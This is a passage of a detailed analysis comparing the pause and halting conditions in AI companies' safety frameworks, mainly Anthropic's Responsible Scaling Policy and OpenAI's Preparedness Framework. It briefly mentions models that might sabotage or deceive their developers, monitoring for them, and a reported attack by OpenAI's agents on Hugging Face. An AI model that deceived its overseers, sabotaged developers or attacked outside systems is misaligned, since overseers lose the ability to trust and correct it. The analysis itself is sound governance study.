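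| Anthropic cannot tell | Safeguards required | No delay required |

In the third row, the two policies are more alike than the dispute over the rewrite might suggest. Under both, a single careless rival can release Anthropic from holding its model back. The commitment became much weaker in the fourth row. Before 2026 the duty applied by default and Anthropic needed a reason to leave it, but now the duty begins only if Anthropic has evidence about other companies. Since developers know little about each other's unreleased models, the situation in the fourth row may well be the most common.

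### What makes a model "highly capable"

Both scenarios that can require a delay use the term "highly capable". Anthropic defines such a model as one that it concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and development, which does not cover weapons. A model that could help a well-resourced team design a new biological weapon would cross a different threshold in the policy. Anthropic promises to respond to that with particular protections, but Appendix A would not require a delay. Under the 2.x versions, crossing a weapons threshold without the safeguards was enough to hold a model back.

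Anthropic can cross the research threshold in two ways. The first is to have models that could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. This bar is far higher than the previous policy's AI R&D-4 threshold, which covered models that could fully automate entry-level research work. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it rewrote the policy, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult".

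The second way is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, for which several things must be true:

1. Anthropic observes or expects a doubling of the rate at which overall AI capabilities improve.
2. The rate is double what Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and also double the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models.
3. It is plausible that the doubling is substantially due to the automation of research or engineering, and not to other causes such as more staff or computing power.
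4. If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

A doubled rate means two years' progress in one year. Anthropic gives the example of a baseline year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Because gains from successive years multiply, doubling that rate means an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year, rather than an 18-fold one.

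The example also shows why making researchers twice as productive may not be enough. If AI doubles the rate of improvement in algorithms but leaves the growth of computing power unchanged, the year's gain is 3 × 9, or 27-fold. The baseline would produce the same gain in a year and a half, so progress is only 1.5 times as fast.

Anthropic only has to find it "plausible" that automation caused the doubling, and it can act on what it expects before the doubling shows up in test results. Both make the commitment stronger. But a doubling is a demanding threshold, and where it falls depends on which earlier progress counts as having happened without AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a capability score used to rise 10 points a year and then rose 15 points a year over three generations of models. If AI research tools caused the speed-up, the baseline is still 10 and the threshold is 20. If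 something else caused it, the baseline becomes 15 and the threshold 30.

### The clarifications of April and July 2026

Anthropic has since revised this definition twice. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of AI progress from the period 2018–2024 into one. Anthropic explained that some readers could have taken this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, when it meant doubling the rate of progress in capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in effect from 2 April, explicitly defines it as doubling the rate of progress.

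Figures from later in the year suggest how far apart the two meanings are. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would have been without AI. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. The productivity figure comes from informal polls and interviews, so it may be much too high. But even a quarter of it would be well above a doubled-productivity threshold, while the estimated rate of progress was just short of double.

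Version 3.4, in July, addressed the subtler case in which AI tools only keep progress from slowing. Suppose a capability score has been rising 10 points a year, but the easy improvements are running out. Without AI tools the rate would fall to 5 points a year, and with them it stays at 10. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided this would not cross the threshold, because there could be a strong argument that progress would continue at a steady rate rather than accelerate. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace, and it admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

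In both revisions, Anthropic chose the reading that is harder to satisfy. It says the April changes did not significantly alter the substance, and it may well be right about what it had originally meant. But anyone who read version 3.0 as a promise about researchers' productivity now has a weaker promise than they thought. The May version changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons but not the one for research.

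### Whether the conditions hold now

The answer changed during the autumn of 2026. Zinner writes that Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2" in its August risk report. In September, Anthropic published Claude Opus 5.5 with a system card, a report on the model, in which it found no sustained doubling due to AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi gives the card's estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

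METR had seen a private version of the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, the private report's figures implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic nevertheless leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

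The 1.9 figure comes from a second publication on the same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express reports a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the data fit a speed-up clearly below or clearly above double. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, it attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI. Outsiders cannot check that attribution properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a comment that thezvi reproduces, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra concluded from her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

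Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market listing, which Zinner quotes, that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It said the decision did not rest on what it had observed from current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic says it does not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model does not seem close to replacing the research staff. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the card covers one model and the prospectus covers where Anthropic expects its research to go.

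Anthropic also wrote in the prospectus that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Readers can therefore only infer from the public record whether Appendix A now requires a delay, and the best-supported inference is that it does not.

The half of the trigger about Anthropic's own models is met or nearly met. The lead scenario covers a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", and Anthropic now expects future models to bring the doubling. It has not said which models or when, so it could still argue that none is imminent.

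The half about competitors is the obstacle. In the lead scenario, Anthropic would need clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. METR's study covered only Anthropic, so it offers no comparison. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. METR also found that Anthropic had three unreleased models better than anything the public had seen. Competitors may have such models too. In the other scenario, Anthropic would need strong evidence that every competitor near the threshold can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Nothing in these documents suggests that Anthropic has either kind of evidence.

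This inference could soon be out of date. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised on 5 November to publish a report within weeks on where the company stands against its policy. If Anthropic concluded in that report that it had a clear and significant lead, it would be committed to delaying until it had the strong argument or lost the lead.

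### "Strongly consider"

In the introduction to Appendix A, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" even in cases that the three scenarios do not cover. The changelog uses weaker wording, noting that Anthropic "may consider" pausing in such cases.

The sentence clarifies that Anthropic may pause outside the scenarios in Appendix A, which someone could have read as a complete list. When it revised the wording in April, Anthropic explained that it can pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, and that this was also true under version 3.0. An employee who argues for a pause can therefore point out that the policy permits one.

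Anthropic does not promise to pause in any other case. The sentence does not specify a dangerous ability or test result that would start the process. A summary that lists "or if safety otherwise requires it" among Anthropic's pause conditions would wrongly present an option to pause as an obligation.

Anthropic used this freedom in November, when it put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the model's safeguards, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that Anthropic had done this "proactively" and not in response to a safety incident. The delay is good evidence that the company will sometimes delay training without being obliged to, but it does not make the sentence in the policy any more binding.

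Amodei (2026) makes a broader statement of his own in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants AI development to slow down, but calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes AI can be built safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is a pause condition of a sort, which uses the word "would" and doesn't depend on what competitors do. It applies if Anthropic's leaders come to think safe AI is impossible, which is a much harder condition to meet than finding that one particular model lacks adequate safeguards.

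### Promises that do not depend on rivals

Anthropic has made a number of promises that hold whatever its competitors do. Version 3.4 sets out a company plan for each kind of danger:

- **Known chemical and biological weapons.** Anthropic will keep or improve its existing level 3 protections. They include classifiers, which are programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, as well as access controls, red-teaming, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and security for the model itself.
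- **New chemical and biological weapons.** It will apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses, identify the most worrying routes to such weapons, and send policymakers recommendations for detecting them early.
- **Models that might sabotage their developers.** It will describe its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall level of risk in its risk reports.
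- **Automated research.** It will complete ambitious security research projects, log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for threats, assess its models systematically for dangerous tendencies, and build an internal red team that finds more jailbreaks than everyone in its public reward programme put together.

The plan for automated research became more pressing in November because Anthropic says it has met the threshold that the plan belongs to. Anthropic had already launched the security research projects by April. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic completed its red-teaming goal on 6 October, ahead of a target of January 2027, after comparing an automated system with its reward programmes covering biological weapons.

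These are promises to do work, and Anthropic has not tied them to stopping anything. For example, it says it will "achieve" comprehensive logging, but it does not say that research must wait until the logging exists. The roadmap goals are even weaker. Anthropic calls them public goals and "not hard commitments", and says it will strive not to make them less ambitious simply because it has failed to achieve them.

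Anthropic also promises to publish a risk report every three to six months, explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. It will acknowledge significant absolute risks even when it thinks it adds little to those already posed by other companies' models. If its own staff begin to use a model that poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has analysed in public, it will publish an analysis within 30 days of determining this. If it decides to go ahead despite considering the risk from the whole industry's models to be high, partly because its own share of that risk is small, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, the benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The policy also has rules on outside review and on who must approve such a decision.

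Anthropic's promise to maintain the level 3 protections is the one closest to its old pause commitment. Anthropic may change the details, but it says it "will maintain equally or more robust measures over time", with no exception for what competitors do. It would break this promise if it released, without these protections, a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make a biological weapon. In practice, the promise is a condition on release for a danger that Anthropic already treats as real. It does not cover training, because nothing in the plan obliges Anthropic to stop developing a model whose protections turn out to be too weak.

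## The halting conditions of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others

Anthropic's firmest remaining promise limits what it may release but lets it keep training. Several competitors say they would also stop training, some in very few words. This section uses version 2 of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, and, for the other companies, the wording METR had collected by December 2025. Any of those companies may have changed its wording since.

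### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It applies only to severe harm, meaning that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches the High level if it could significantly increase an existing danger, and the Critical level if it could create an unprecedented kind of danger.

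In cybersecurity, a High model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate the search for useful flaws and ways to exploit them. A Critical model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems with no human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal. A model needs to fit only one of the two descriptions to reach a level.

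If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI promises not to release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and to apply strong security controls during development. OpenAI can continue training the model in the meantime. If the model reaches that level in cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires safeguards against the model itself misbehaving before staff can use it on a large scale.

At the Critical level, OpenAI's framework requires it to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. "Halt" is as firm as any verb in these frameworks, but "specified" is weak, because this rule alone would let OpenAI resume training once it had written the safeguards and controls down. A separate rule closes most of this gap by requiring safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during the development of any Critical system,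 whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Together, the two rules require OpenAI to stop, specify the safeguards and put them in place before continuing.

In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet written the standard for ending a halt. It said that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. The halt was therefore the default for any model that reached that level before the update, which is a strength of the commitment. Its weakness is that OpenAI writes the standard itself. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an online forum, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards generally don't say how sure OpenAI must be that they work. That is a fair complaint about "sufficiently minimize", since OpenAI might judge that almost any safeguards it built meet that standard. The complaint is weaker against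 the duty to stop.

OpenAI could also avoid the halt by deciding that a model is not Critical. Before release, it runs automated tests on every model the framework covers, with certain scores fixed in advance as signs that a model may have reached a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs the results with other evidence, and may ask for deeper work, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. OpenAI treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, and will start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold. If OpenAI forecasts that a model will become Critical, the model needs extra safeguards during development as well. But OpenAI has not promised to halt whenever it cannot rule out that a model is Critical.

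OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI research is especially demanding. A model can meet it by being a research agent better than any human scientist, or by helping to produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, which would shrink to about four weeks, implying that it originally took about 20. If "several months" means three, OpenAI could build three generations, or well over a year's progress at the 2024 rate, before meeting the second test. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, far short of OpenAI's fivefold speed-up.

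### OpenAI's clause on rivals without safeguards

OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, so a rival that is only about to do so would not count, as it would have under the last version of Anthropic's old escape clause. Three more conditions apply:

- OpenAI judges that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
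- It announces publicly that it is making the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to show this.

These are real restrictions, and the public announcement is the easiest for outsiders to check. The other two are looser than they look. The first is a test of marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to that already posed by other developers' models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival's unprotected model has raised the yearly chance of a biological attack from 1 percent to 3 percent. A second unprotected model might raise it only to 3.2 percent, because anyone who wants such help can already get it. OpenAI could reasonably call that increase small. But if five developers made the same judgement and each added 0.2 points, the chance would reach 4 percent, even though no single developer had meaningfully increased it.

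The requirement to be more protective than the other developer sets a minimum that depends on that developer's safeguards. If the other developer has none, even a fairly crude filter would be more protective.

OpenAI also takes rivals into account, less conspicuously, in its ordinary release decisions. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models and any public evidence about those companies' safeguards. OpenAI doesn't attach the three conditions to this judgement. A rival's careless release could therefore make OpenAI's safeguards seem sufficient without OpenAI formally lowering its requirements.

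OpenAI's clause on rivals does not mention halts, but it covers Critical models. If OpenAI used it to lower the requirements for those models, they would presumably be easier to specify and meet, and the halt could end sooner. Rivals have less influence over whether a model counts as High for biological weapons, because OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, and a rival's release in 2026 does not change that baseline.

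### The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. Most of the document dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and models were now approaching or reaching its thresholds. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published the same day, cites the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity.

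No new version seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so version 2 is still the standard for judging OpenAI, which continues to use its levels. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, two weeks after the company announced the rewrite. OpenAI had expected, but not promised, to update the framework before any model reached that level. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November the company rated another model Critical and released it to a small group of vetted customers. A Critical rating therefore does not prevent release once OpenAI considers the safeguards sufficient.

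In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which is easy to mistake for the rewrite because the names are similar. It describes how OpenAI's practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer document may define catastrophic risk differently.

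OpenAI has also described stricter practices in blog posts. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, it writes that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, continues. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. Such a rule would be considerably stricter than the halt in version 2, because it would apply to every frontier run, whatever the model's level. But OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and describes its guidelines as initial, with a framework to codify them still to come.

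By 18 November, OpenAI was using firmer language. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outsiders, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. This is OpenAI's current practice, which the company could change without revising its framework. The paper adds only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's decisions.

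On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared standards that would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The thresholds might be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI also wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control. Like Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, this statement describes an extreme case and sets no test for any particular model.

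### Google DeepMind: a firm rule for release and a soft one for training

Google DeepMind's thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, are capability levels at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.0 of its framework sets these levels for misuse, AI research, and models that might act against their developers' wishes. An alert threshold is a test result indicating that a model may be close to one of these levels.

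In 2024, if an alert came before safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind could either put work on hold or add other protocols. In the passages of version 3.0 that METR quotes as its halting conditions, the company describes when it may proceed. If its risk assessment finds that a model has reached a level for misuse or AI research, it will treat the risk of further development or deployment as acceptable "if, for example" its safeguards have reduced the risk to an appropriate level and the model is secure enough. The words "for example" leave room for other grounds. The company does not say in these passages what it will do if the risk is unacceptable.

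One can infer that Google DeepMind would then stop, since a company has little reason to define acceptable risk if it means to accept every risk. METR counts the passage as a halting condition for both development and deployment, presumably for roughly this reason. But Google DeepMind could still decide whether to pause training after an alert, and if it carried on, an outsider could not point to a sentence it had broken.

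The rule for release is much firmer. Once a model has reached one of these levels, Google DeepMind will release it externally "only after" the appropriate governance function (whichever internal body has the authority) finds the safety case adequate. For models that can automate AI research, the same rule also covers large-scale internal deployment. This addition is significant because such a model might do most of its damage, or speed up AI research the most, inside the company that built it.

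Google DeepMind recommends a level of security for each capability level, but two alternatives make the requirement easier to meet. The company may accept a lower level if it matches or exceeds the security of other models with similar abilities. If "other models" includes competitors' models, poor security across the industry would lower the level Google DeepMind has to achieve. The company may also go ahead if it judges that the benefits of openly releasing the model's weights outweigh the risks. It could not recall the weights after releasing them, so a mistake would be permanent.

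### Meta: when a model "uniquely" enables a catastrophe

Meta starts from a list of threat scenarios in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons. In one of them, small groups of people with low or moderate skills become able to carry out complex chemical and biological laboratory work. According to the text that METR quotes, a model is at Meta's critical threshold if three things are true:

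1. It would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out at least one of the scenarios.
2. That scenario is potentially sufficient to produce a catastrophe.
3. Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the way it proposes to deploy the model.

Meta says it will stop developing a model if the model would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of the catastrophic scenarios in its framework and the risk can't be mitigated. If a model would significantly help with a scenario but not make it possible, Meta rates it as high risk and says it won't release it until it has reduced the risk to moderate.

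"Uniquely" makes this a causal test, which a model meets only if it makes possible an attack that would be impossible without it. This excludes a model that makes an attack much cheaper or more likely if a determined group could have carried out the attack without it. It might also exclude a model if a rival's model could do the same thing.

Meta has no explicit condition that lets it continue if a competitor has released a similarly dangerous model, but its thresholds could have the same effect, depending on what it compares its own model with. It bases the thresholds on what "frontier AI" would uniquely enable, which suggests a comparison with a world that has no frontier AI. In that case, a rival's release would make no difference. But it defines the critical threshold by what "the model" would uniquely enable, which suggests a comparison with everything else available, including other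 companies' models. Suppose that a competitor publishes a model that can coach a novice through making a nerve agent, and Meta then builds a model that is just as good at it. On the second reading, Meta would not have to stop, because its model enables nothing unique, even though the attack is now possible with either model.

The third condition narrows the trigger further, because whether a risk can be mitigated depends on how Meta plans to release the model. Meta might find a risk impossible to mitigate if it publishes the weights, since anyone could remove the safeguards, but manageable if it keeps the model on its own servers. It could then change the release plan and continue development.

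Meta's description of what happens next is stronger. If a model "appears" to uniquely enable a scenario, Meta will pause development while it investigates whether other barriers to a catastrophe remain. This pause could begin early, because it is much easier to establish that a model appears to enable a scenario than that it does. If Meta finds another barrier, it updates its framework with the new scenario and reassesses the model, which may put it at a lower threshold. If it finds none, it will not develop the model further until it has identified adequate mitigations. Like OpenAI's "specified", this condition requires less than putting the mitigations in place.

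Dangers outside Meta's scenarios do not start this process. The ability to automate AI research would matter mainly because someone might use it to make a model better at hacking or weapon-making, and Meta says its tests account for this.

### xAI: numbers and benefits

xAI relies more on benchmark scores than most developers, and its conditions concern release only. In the text that METR quotes, xAI accepts the risk of deploying a model if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal test of biology and chemistry, and is dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK.

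These are the most precise conditions in any of the frameworks, and a failure would be easy to recognise if xAI published the results. But both criteria measure how the model behaves with its safeguards on. A model capable of explaining how to make a pathogen could pass the biology test by refusing to answer. Testing with safeguards on is reasonable for a decision about release, provided the refusals withstand attempts to get round them. It does not measure how dangerous the model would be if someone stole it and trained the refusals away.

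The limits are also fairly lenient. A model with a 4 percent chance of answering each restricted question, independently of the others, would pass, yet someone who asked it 50 such questions would have an 87 percent chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.96⁵⁰). One answer is far from enough to make a weapon, so this doesn't prove that the limit is unsafe, but it does show that a model can pass while falling well short of the reliable refusal that Karnofsky described. On MASK, a model that was dishonest in 49 percent of cases would pass.

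xAI's framework also has a passage under which the expected benefits of a model may outweigh the risk that a particular benchmark indicates. xAI could argue, for instance, that a model with a worrying score on a hacking test would help defenders more than attackers. The argument might even be right, since the same skill finds flaws for both. But the exception turns a precise condition into a matter of judgement. Anyone can see that 6 percent is above a limit of 5 percent, whereas a forecast of benefits depends on assumptions that xAI chooses. xAI describes its thresholds and procedures in general as ones it "may utilize", which gives it further room.

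### Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA and the smaller developers

Microsoft makes one of the broadest promises. It will pause development and deployment if it identifies "a risk we cannot sufficiently mitigate", and the pause will last until mitigation practices catch up, according to the text in METR's collection. The commitment is worded as "will", with no exception for competitors. The only uncertainty is what counts as "cannot sufficiently mitigate". A team that has no adequate safeguard today but expects one in six months may well believe that it can mitigate the risk, and keep working.

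Amazon promises not to deploy a model that reaches one of its critical thresholds until it has "identified and implemented" appropriate additional safeguards. The word "implemented" makes clear that the safeguards must be in place before deployment, which OpenAI and Meta leave unclear in their halting sentences. Amazon's promise does not cover training, and it applies when evaluations show that a model has reached a threshold, so inconclusive results would probably not prevent deployment.

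NVIDIA mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". Having these mechanisms does not oblige the company to use them, and NVIDIA does not say in that sentence what would make a pause necessary.

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, commits to restricting deployment if it cannot achieve the required protection against misuse, and to pausing further development of a model's capabilities if it cannot achieve the required security. This matches the distinction in Anthropic's 2023 policy between the risks of using a model and the risks of merely having one.

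Magic will halt development if its models pass certain benchmark scores before it has adequate tests for dangerous abilities, and the halt will last until the tests are ready. This condition is unusual because most companies commit to act only after a test shows a danger, which lets a company with poor tests continue. Magic's planned response to a serious danger found by a test is vaguer, and may include pausing development "in the worst case". Naver, a South Korean internet company, writes that it "should only deploy" systems whose safeguards have proved effective.

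Some companies that signed the Seoul commitments have not published a framework. METR names six in a version of its running list that already includes NVIDIA's framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. By then, IBM had summarised its existing practices but had not published a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones.

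### Why promises to halt training are rarer and vaguer

METR counts nine frameworks with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. Amazon, xAI and Naver have conditions only for deployment, while Magic and NVIDIA have them only for development. The totals are close, but definite commitments not to release a model are more common than definite commitments to stop training. The eight development frameworks include NVIDIA's unspecified mechanism and Google DeepMind's description of acceptable risk, neither of which clearly obliges the developer to stop training. Some deployment conditions are also weak, such as Naver's, which uses "should".

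The totals also depend on how METR classified borderline sentences and which policy versions it used. METR does not count Magic among the companies with conditions for halting deployment, although Magic says that safeguards "will be required" before wide release if its tests find a danger. For Anthropic, METR counts version 2.2, under which the company would pause training a comparable model until its security was good enough. Under the current policy, Anthropic's duty to delay training depends on its rivals.

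METR gives two good reasons for wanting promises about training. Theft is a risk, and developers can find and correct some problems only during training, such as a model that deceives them about its goals. METR does not explain why companies promise less about this stage, but three explanations seem plausible.

Many of the frameworks focus mostly on misuse by customers, which a company can prevent by withholding the model. A company needs to stop training only if it is also worried about theft, sabotage or loss of control.

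Companies also know less about a model in the middle of training. OpenAI tests every covered model before deployment, but tests a version during development only if its forecasts suggest a severe risk before release. Companies can't easily make precise promises about a stage for which they may have no test results.

The third explanation is that stopping training can set a company back more than delaying a release. A company that delays a release can still use the model and build on it, whereas one that stops training may also fall behind on every later model. The European Union's code of practice is evidence that a precise promise is possible. Its signatories agree to proceed with development, release or use only if they determine that the risks are acceptable. This makes the rule for training as firm as the rule for release, although signatories still judge for themselves what is acceptable.

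### The conditions side by side

The table simplifies the wording of each company's main halting conditions. "None stated" means the halting clause itself has no such condition. The table omits Cohere because METR found no halting condition in its framework.

| Company | Trigger | Action | Stage covered | Competitor condition | Decision-maker | Version and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A "highly capable" model, with evidence that Anthropic leads or that all close rivals are well protected | Delay until it has a strong safety argument, loses its lead or matches its rivals | Training and release | Yes, as part of the trigger | Anthropic, on its best judgement | 3.4, July 2026 |
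| OpenAI | High or Critical capability without sufficient safeguards | No release at High; halt development at Critical | Release at High; both at Critical | May lower safeguards if a rival lacks comparable ones | Chief executive or a delegate; the board may reverse | 2, April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | A critical capability level without an adequate safety case | No external release; a hold on training only implied | Release, and large-scale internal use for AI research | Security may match that of similar models | "Appropriate governance function" | 3.0, as of December 2025 |
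| Meta | Model "uniquely" enables a catastrophe scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Stop development; no release at the high threshold | Training and release | Possibly, through "uniquely" | None stated | As of December 2025 |
| xAI | Model fails limits on restricted answers or dishonesty | Fails the criteria for release, unless benefits outweigh the risk | Release | None stated | None stated | August 2025 |
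| Microsoft | A risk it "cannot sufficiently mitigate" | Pause | Training and release | None stated | None stated | As of December 2025 |
| Amazon | Critical threshold reached and safeguards inadequate | No release until it has implemented more safeguards | Release | None stated | None stated | As of December 2025 |
| NVIDIA | "When necessary" | Mechanisms to pause | Training | None stated | None stated | As of December 2025 |
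| G42 | Required safeguards or security out of reach | Restrict release; pause development | Both, for different reasons | None stated | None stated | As of December 2025 |
| Magic | Tests not ready in time, or a dangerous ability found | Halt until tests are ready; may pause for a danger | Training | None stated | None stated | As of December 2025 |
| Naver | Safeguards not proved effective | "Should" not deploy | Release | None stated | None stated | As of December 2025 |

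### Why there is no single ranking

How the rows rank from strongest to weakest depends on the situation considered.

If a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon and its developer's safeguards kept failing, OpenAI and Amazon would have to withhold the model but could continue training. Microsoft would have to stop both deployment and training if it accepted that it could not mitigate the risk. Microsoft's promise is the strongest of the three in this case, but it also depends most on the company admitting failure.

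If a model can do the work of a superhuman research scientist, OpenAI's promise is the strictest, because its framework names this ability and requires a halt. Anthropic would have to delay only if it had the right evidence about its rivals. Amazon would have to keep the model from customers but could use it to build the next one. Meta has no scenario for this ability.

The order changes again if a competitor has already released a comparable model without safeguards. OpenAI may then weaken its own safeguards, Anthropic need not delay, and Meta's model might no longer enable anything unique. Amazon's promise not to release and Microsoft's promise to pause have no such exception, so they might be the strongest when commercial pressure is greatest.

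Google DeepMind's framework covers more dangers than OpenAI's, including manipulation and models that act against their developers' wishes, and it refers to a judgement about risk before further development. But its wording is soft, so it would be hard to prove that the company should have stopped training. OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" is firm, so a breach would be easy to identify, but it applies only to the few models that reach the Critical level. The wording alone can't determine which company should rank higher, because that depends on how likely a Critical model is and how far one trusts Google DeepMind's judgement.

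Some commitments can still be ranked without deciding which part of their wording matters most. Microsoft's promise to pause development is stronger than NVIDIA's mechanism for doing so, because Microsoft names a trigger, says that it will act and also covers release. Amazon's refusal to deploy is stronger than Naver's "should" for a similar reason. In each pair, the stronger commitment is at least as strong as the other in every part that can be compared. Among OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, no company's commitment is stronger than all the others in this way.

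## Promises that depend on competitors or can be rewritten

OpenAI's and Anthropic's commitments under their frameworks can weaken if a competitor is careless, and each company can also rewrite its own framework. In both cases, it is doubtful whether a promise constrains a company that can get out of it when keeping it becomes burdensome. Most of the public argument about this concerns Anthropic's February 2026 revision. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and many of the replies were critical.

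### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic's main argument is that AI safety is a collective-action problem, in which no company can get a safe result alone because the danger depends on what every leading developer does. If one careful company stops while the others continue, the danger remains and a less careful company takes the lead. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also argues that a company that falls behind loses its ability to do useful safety research.

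Karnofsky expects that, in the present political climate, a company's pause would not alarm governments into acting. He thinks the company would look deluded and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire people. He compares AI development to a race in which the leader can most credibly propose a draw, so a company that drops back may also lose influence over whether everyone stops.

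Under its old policy, Anthropic had to act when it could no longer show that a model was safe, but to persuade anyone else it would have to show that the model was dangerous. Karnofsky calls the gap between these two points the "grey zone". Anthropic turned on its level 3 protections in May 2025 because it could not make a good enough case that the risk from weapons was low. More than nine months later, despite a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic says laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. If it had paused for those nine months, it would have been asking its rivals to respond to a danger it could not demonstrate.

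Karnofsky's other main argument is that companies are tempted not to admit reaching a threshold that would require them to pause or slow down sharply. In early 2026, Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing the old policy's next thresholds within two years. People generally understood those thresholds to require protection against state-backed hackers. Karnofsky thought Anthropic could not achieve this in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities, although he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions.

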